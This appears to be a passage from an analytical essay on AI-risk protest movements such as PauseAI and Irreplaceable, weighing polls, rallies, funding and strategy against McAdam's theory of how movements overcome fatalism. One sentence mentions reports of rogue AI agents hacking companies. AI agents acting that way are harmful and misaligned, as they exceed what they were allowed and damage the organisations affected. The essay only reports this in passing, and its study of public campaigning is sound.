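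Even good figures on each belief would not show how many people hold both. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of adults think AI risk unjust and 40 percent think that people like them can help stop it. The share who hold both beliefs could be anywhere from zero, if the 40 percent are exactly the people who see no injustice, to 40 percent, if all of them see one. If the two beliefs were unrelated, it would be 24 percent. In general, the overlap can't exceed the smaller figure or be less than the sum of the two minus 100.

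The same arithmetic can be more informative with real numbers. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64 percent thought that companies should never develop superhuman AI, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. Since 67 percent expected it to be developed, at least 31 percent must have held both views. Some of them may have expected developers to make it safe first, but the most common expectation was that developers would take minimal safeguards. Much of that 31 percent therefore seems to have expected something they opposed. If they also thought it wrong and beyond their power to prevent, they seem to fit the top right cell of the table.

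### The comparison with climate change

In 2017 McAdam asked a similar question about climate change, which had produced little grassroots activism in the United States despite all the attention it received. Working through the parts of his own model, he argued that Americans had become aware of the problem at an especially bad time in their politics, and that the organizations that took it up were ill suited to mobilizing ordinary people. The issue was also too ill-defined to frame well. No group "owned" it as Black Americans had owned civil rights, and its worst effects seemed far off.

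Partisan division looks like a smaller obstacle for AI than for climate change. Climate change sharply divides the American parties, while Democrats and Republicans in the AI Policy Institute survey were within a percentage point of each other on whether companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI. But neither party has made AI its own issue. Labow reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trust the Republicans more.

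The organizational obstacle applies to AI risk almost unchanged. Much of the work on AI risk is done by research institutes and policy groups, which are good at writing reports and briefing officials. PauseAI is a small exception. PauseAI Deutschland has 15 local groups, and the 153 professors who back its appeal for an agreement on AI safety outnumber the people who came to the Brandenburg Gate. But it has nothing like the Black churches that civil rights organizers could draw on.

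Another obstacle is that no particular group sees a danger to everyone as its own issue. People seem to expect even job losses, a much more familiar worry, to happen to others. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70 percent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Still, workers in threatened occupations could treat job losses as their own issue, which no group can do with extinction. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver who can already picture driverless trucks running on his interstate day and night.

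The time horizon may be easier to change. Bryson Gillette's respondents thought superhuman AI was much further off than expert-level AI, and few expected one to lead quickly to the other. If they came to believe superhuman AI was only a few years away, this obstacle would largely disappear. But they would also have less time to organize, and might find it harder to believe they could still stop it.

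Data centers are one AI issue that clearly affects particular communities, whose residents can talk to one another about it. The share of Americans opposed to new ones in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center survey waves, four months apart, while the share who thought the government had regulated AI too little barely moved. But opponents' complaints are mostly not about AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered them three possible reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. A strong local campaign on these grounds could block a data center without making anyone more hopeful about preventing human extinction.

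The school strikes show that the obstacles McAdam identified can be overcome. In August 2018 the 15-year-old Greta Thunberg began skipping school to protest outside the Swedish parliament, and by September 2019 millions of people were joining climate strikes around the world. Climate change was still as global and gradual as before, but students had claimed ownership of the issue by pointing out that they would live with consequences their leaders would not. This argument also brought the distant future within a single lifetime. Schools gave the students a mobilizing structure, since pupils meet every day and can see which friends have walked out. The strikes are only a partial answer to McAdam, because they were strongest in Europe and he was asking about the United States.

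Young people might do the same for AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47 percent of adults under 30 think it does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. The AI Policy Institute, by contrast, found voters under 35 the least concerned of any age group, perhaps because it used a volunteer sample or asked them to weigh concern against excitement. Young people also have a stronger generational complaint about jobs than about extinction. Older people will escape the worst of global warming, and many have finished their careers, but if AI killed everyone ten years from now, most of today's politicians would die too.

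### Government signals in autumn 2026

In McAdam's model, people may become more hopeful when officials start to treat an issue differently, as Du Bois did when Roosevelt called lynching murder. On September 22, 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and 17 other heads of state and government signed a call for binding AI standards, according to taz's *Staatschefs fordern Regeln für menschliche Kontrolle* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump, by contrast, resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. His resistance probably affects the chances of a pause more than the 18 signatures do, since several of the leading AI companies are American. It might also mobilize people, as threats sometimes do.

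The European call is some evidence that governments might restrain AI development, but much weaker evidence that the public can make them do it. The NAACP had campaigned against lynching for decades before Roosevelt spoke, so Du Bois had reason to see the remark as a response to pressure. By contrast, the call for AI standards came after very little protest, and about ten days after the company heads' warnings. A German who followed the news that month could reasonably have concluded that governments listen to technology executives, or that the chancellor was dealing with the issue and there was no need to protest.

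PauseAI Deutschland held its November rally less than six weeks later, on the day before the federal government's digital summit. It wanted Germany to open negotiations on an international AI agreement with other EU members and partners such as Britain, which was well within Merz's power. The rally was a good opportunity to push him further, so the turnout of about 90 people suggests that his signature had not persuaded many Germans that they could.

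## How do pause campaigns try to make AI risk feel changeable?

PauseAI's leaders think that fatalism helps keep the AI race going. (PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.) In mid-2026, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, published *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which sets out the group's strategy and asks for money to carry it out. They argue that the belief that nobody can stop AI development is self-fulfilling. People who hold it don't campaign, so politicians hear from nobody and do nothing, and development continues.

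They illustrate this with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who believes an expert's briefing on AI risk but does nothing because no voter has written to her. At a conference in Brussels in February, a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support.

McAdam made much the same argument about fatalism, but da Rui and Fournes do not cite his 1982 idea of cognitive liberation. They cite only his 1986 study of Freedom Summer and his 1993 article with Paulsen, which are about who joins a movement. Matching their remedies to injustice, efficacy and organization is therefore an application of McAdam's theory, not how they describe their own work.

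### One demand and small actions

PauseAI's only public demand is a pause. Da Rui and Fournes would back another policy if it seemed more likely to prevent catastrophe, but they think a movement can't rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". In McAdam's terms, the single demand supports collective efficacy, because people need a defined goal to judge whether they could achieve it.

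People also need a reason to think they could win a pause. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes. One is a treaty like those that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The other is a pause by a company in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, and TSMC makes them with machines from ASML, so PauseAI argues that the whole industry would pause if any of these companies did. That is an overstatement, because Google trains models on chips of its own design, and a halt in production would not switch off the chips already in data centers. Still, the supply chain route gives worried people something more definite to picture than the end of "the race".

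Neither route gives an ordinary person much to do. PauseAI offers Activoice, a tool that lets people send personalized emails to politicians in under a minute. It is meant to strengthen the belief that "people like me" can help, which polls on AI have hardly measured. An Australian volunteer who replied to the essay had spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician. At the volunteer's first meeting, a staff member said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised". The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and offers to have someone experienced accompany volunteers to meetings.

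Da Rui and Fournes think politicians look at how many people write and how committed they seem, and don't expect the emails' arguments to persuade anyone. They reason that someone who takes the time to work out whom to contact and what to say will probably remember the issue at the next election. But Activoice does much of that work for the sender, so each email is weaker evidence of commitment. Sending one may also do little for the sender's confidence, since the only visible result may be an automatic reply, whereas Black residents of Montgomery could watch the buses go by nearly empty.

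### Groups, friends and sudden events

PauseAI tries to build mobilizing structures through local groups. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a local leader plan a first event, travels to the city for it, and then brings the new group into a monthly call. The national chapter suggests meeting topics and tries to keep the group going if its leader has to leave. The plan is for organizers to train other organizers, so that growth doesn't depend on hiring staff.

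Da Rui and Fournes recruit mainly people whom their volunteers already know. They take from Freedom Summer the lesson that once everyone is convinced, ties to other participants matter more than conviction. They take from McAdam and Paulsen that a tie leads someone to join when joining fits how they already see themselves, for instance as a worried parent. A colleague who finds the subject embarrassing makes that person less likely to join. The groups are meant to be places where worrying about AI is ordinary.

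A visible group of supporters could also strengthen efficacy. People who think their worry is unusual keep quiet about it, so other worried people think they are unusual too. Fournes compares this to choosing a restaurant for a date, where a crowded but mediocre one feels safer than an empty one with a wonderful reputation. Visible supporters show worried people that others share their concern, which can make joining feel safer.

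PauseAI also prepares for events that might suddenly bring in many people. Da Rui and Fournes call such a surge a "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, and think that only an existing movement can make use of it. By mid-2026 PauseAI had used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Preparing in this way is again a matter of organization, and McAdam also thought that existing groups let people act quickly.

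Injustice gets the least attention. Da Rui and Fournes accuse some companies and governments of recklessly racing "without the world's consent", but the frame they hope will unite people is that humanity faces a "coordination failure", with a handful of AI companies caught in a race. A coordination failure has no obvious culprit. This probably makes it easier for politicians and company heads to join in, since they needn't admit wrongdoing, but it gives supporters a rather weak version of what Gamson called a "they".

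PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with job loss, a more familiar grievance, and tries to lead people from there to concern about extinction. The French chapter held three simultaneous demonstrations, found six partner organizations and estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails. But someone who fears for their job may retrain or hope to retire in time, rather than blame the companies or look for others to protest with.

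### What PauseAI has to show for it

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026 and had groups in more than 15 countries. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Twelve chapters took part in its first coordinated campaign, before an AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. Eight members of the European Parliament came to the Brussels conference. The French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff.

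These figures measure activity but don't show whether anyone came to feel more able to change things. PauseAI had no participation numbers before Activoice. In a comment under PauseAI's fundraising appeal, one volunteer, a software developer, wrote that a talk from a PauseAI conference gave them hope, and that they quit their job to volunteer full time after attending the next conference. People whom the campaign left discouraged are unlikely to comment there.

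The campaigns' nearest thing to a victory may have been in Britain, where sixty policymakers signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press coverage of the letter revealed that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes note the sequence but do not claim to have caused the change. If the letter helped, it was the kind of modest early success that McAdam thought new movements need, though few people outside AI policy will have heard of it.

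The money for all this was due to run out in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand much faster. Meanwhile, national chapters were becoming separate legal bodies that had to raise their own funds. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that his chapter cost about £100,000 a year and that the global organization could pay for it only until the end of June. In its appeal for donations, PauseAI UK said it had about three months of money left.

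Campaigners had been preparing for an event like the one in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction and there were reports of rogue AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). On November 21, about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's London headquarters to Downing Street, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. That was more than three times the turnout in February, when several organizations shared the organizing. Ciudad CCS names only PauseAI UK as the organizer in November.

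PauseAI UK therefore kept going after its warnings about money, and the German chapter was also still holding rallies in November. It is still unclear whether the global organization found new funding. The chapters now have to fund themselves, so their survival doesn't show whether it did.

The surge supports the argument for being ready, but it also depended heavily on news of events that PauseAI did not cause. Collecting names was also much easier than getting people to march. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, the November march drew only 5 percent of that number.

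### The walkout of October 20

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national union leaders launched the American nonprofit Irreplaceable in August 2026. On October 20 it held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules for the technology. The event's web page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partners, and Irreplaceable later raised the number to 22. They included the Women's March, the young climate activists of the Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. Unlike PauseAI, which is trying to grow an organization from small local groups, Irreplaceable drew on organizations that already had members. This is closer to what civil rights organizers did with the churches.

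The page also makes a stronger case that the situation is unjust. At the top, Irreplaceable quotes AI developers on the danger of their own work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10 percent "within the next decade", and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave warnings. The organizers then accuse the companies of "racing ahead anyway, betting that we stay quiet". The quotations support the charge that the companies know the danger, and the campaigners can cite them instead of defending a forecast of their own.

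A warning like Hubinger's can change as it spreads. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes protesters taking a "scientists' warning" to Downing Street, though the 10 percent figure was one researcher's personal estimate. Foot reports a 10 percent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", several years sooner than Hubinger's wording implies.

To show that public pressure can work, Irreplaceable cites the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Experts called it naive, the organizers write, but a million people filled New York's Central Park in June 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The comparison is encouraging but oversimplified. The superpowers never adopted the freeze the marchers wanted. They signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, but Soviet politics had changed a great deal by then, and it is hard to say how much credit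 the marchers deserve.

Activists rallied in 50 US cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported plans for a mass walkout in the Boston area. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. There seems to be no reliable national count. If San Francisco's turnout was typical, the total would be about 1,200, but a campus where students could leave class may have drawn far more people than an office in an industrial district.

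No freeze followed the walkout, though expecting one within weeks would be unreasonable. In early September, before the walkout, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI, so the walkout didn't prompt the bill. Activists from different causes may have met through the walkout, which could matter later.

### The case against a mass movement

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think it should not try to build a movement. The policy analyst Anton Leicht has argued against it, partly because the founders of a mass movement cannot control what it becomes. A reader of da Rui and Fournes passed on a similar worry from a group chat, that other interests could take over the political will a movement creates, and that the result might be more entrenched AI companies or a Chinese lead. The people in the chat cited the Interstate Commerce Commission,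 a US railroad regulator that the industry came to dominate. Another reader objected that this is an argument against regulators in general, since companies can capture one whether or not the public asked for it.

Someone in the same chat favored private diplomacy instead, which is harder for outsiders to take over. Governments sometimes act on AI without public pressure. One commenter cited a US government ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible public constituency had demanded. Fournes replied that if one president can ban something overnight without public support, another can undo the ban just as fast. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but they think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing.

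Campaigns about extinction already risk drifting into general campaigns against AI. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came to the February march over present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. An attendee disputed this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

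Pull The Plug's invitation to the London march of December 5, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction. Some placards at the march, however, read "Stop AI before it stops us". The climate group Extinction Rebellion co-organized the march, and hundreds of people came, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

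PauseAI guards against drift with a charter that binds every chapter and a brand license that the global organization can revoke. Da Rui and Fournes add that a precise demand makes it easier to notice when somebody is trying to change it. These rules should work fairly well inside PauseAI, but they don't bind the much larger number of people who are angry about AI for other reasons. Those people could still start a movement if PauseAI gave up on building one. A commenter who knows PauseAI well thought that a public movement on AI was unavoidable, and that if PauseAI didn't lead it, another group would, perhaps over jobs or copyright.

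Polarization is harder to avoid for a coalition like Irreplaceable's. Many of its partners belong to the American left, and the senators it quotes, Sanders and Chris Murphy, both caucus with the Democrats. A month before the walkout, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, had already dismissed AI protests. PauseAI tries to stay nonpartisan because it thinks it needs supporters from across the political mainstream within two or three years. But a new group that avoids taking sides has fewer existing organizations to draw on.

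### What if hope fails?

Convincing people that they are in mortal danger and can prevent it is risky, because they may later decide they can't. McAdam linked the decline of the civil rights movement to falling belief that change was possible. Most disappointed campaigners would probably quit, but a few might turn to violence, especially if they still thought extinction was near.

Da Rui and Fournes rate the damage from violence as "catastrophic" unless PauseAI responds fast, and they promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates it. They also argue that fear of AI is rising anyway, and that frightened people will turn to more hostile outlets if nobody offers a peaceful one. That is plausible, since a frightened person who joins a group has others to restrain them. But a successful campaign also increases the number of frightened people, and there is no good evidence yet about which effect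 is larger. They offer less against discouragement, mainly clearly defined work and meetings meant to leave people feeling more capable.

Campaigns also need to be honest about the odds, because supporters may be disappointed. Da Rui and Fournes respond that the claim that a pause is unachievable is another self-fulfilling belief. They are partly right, but that doesn't settle how much the belief affects the odds. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a treaty is 5 percent if hardly anyone campaigns and 15 percent if millions do. Fatalism would then be a serious mistake, because campaigning would triple the chance, but the campaign would still probably fail. Its leaders could honestly tell people that their effort matters, but not that a pause is likely.

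Some supporters openly doubt that a pause treaty will happen. The Australian director initially put the chance at about 15 percent, and still put it at "nowhere near 50%" after recent events had raised that estimate. Another reader worried that PauseAI had no presence in the United States or China, the countries whose signatures matter most, and guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers proposed it as if Australian ones did. A volunteer replied that countries outside the US-China rivalry could propose a deal without making it look like surrender, but neither the reader nor the volunteer had any real evidence.

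Campaigners express fewer of these doubts in their slogans. Joseph Miller told Foot that PauseAI's request is "easier than climate change", because nobody has to stop using energy. The request is easier for the public, but it also requires rival governments to give up a technology that each hopes will make it richer and stronger.

Da Rui and Fournes also answer that an organized public would help any serious safety policy, even if a pause never happens. In a reply to readers, PauseAI described that public as the "real product" of its work and the pause as the demand it organizes around. This strategy is reasonable, and PauseAI has published it openly, but in a long essay for people who already follow AI safety. Most volunteers will have seen a placard or a petition asking for a pause. If the pause fails and PauseAI still calls the movement a success, some of them may feel misled.
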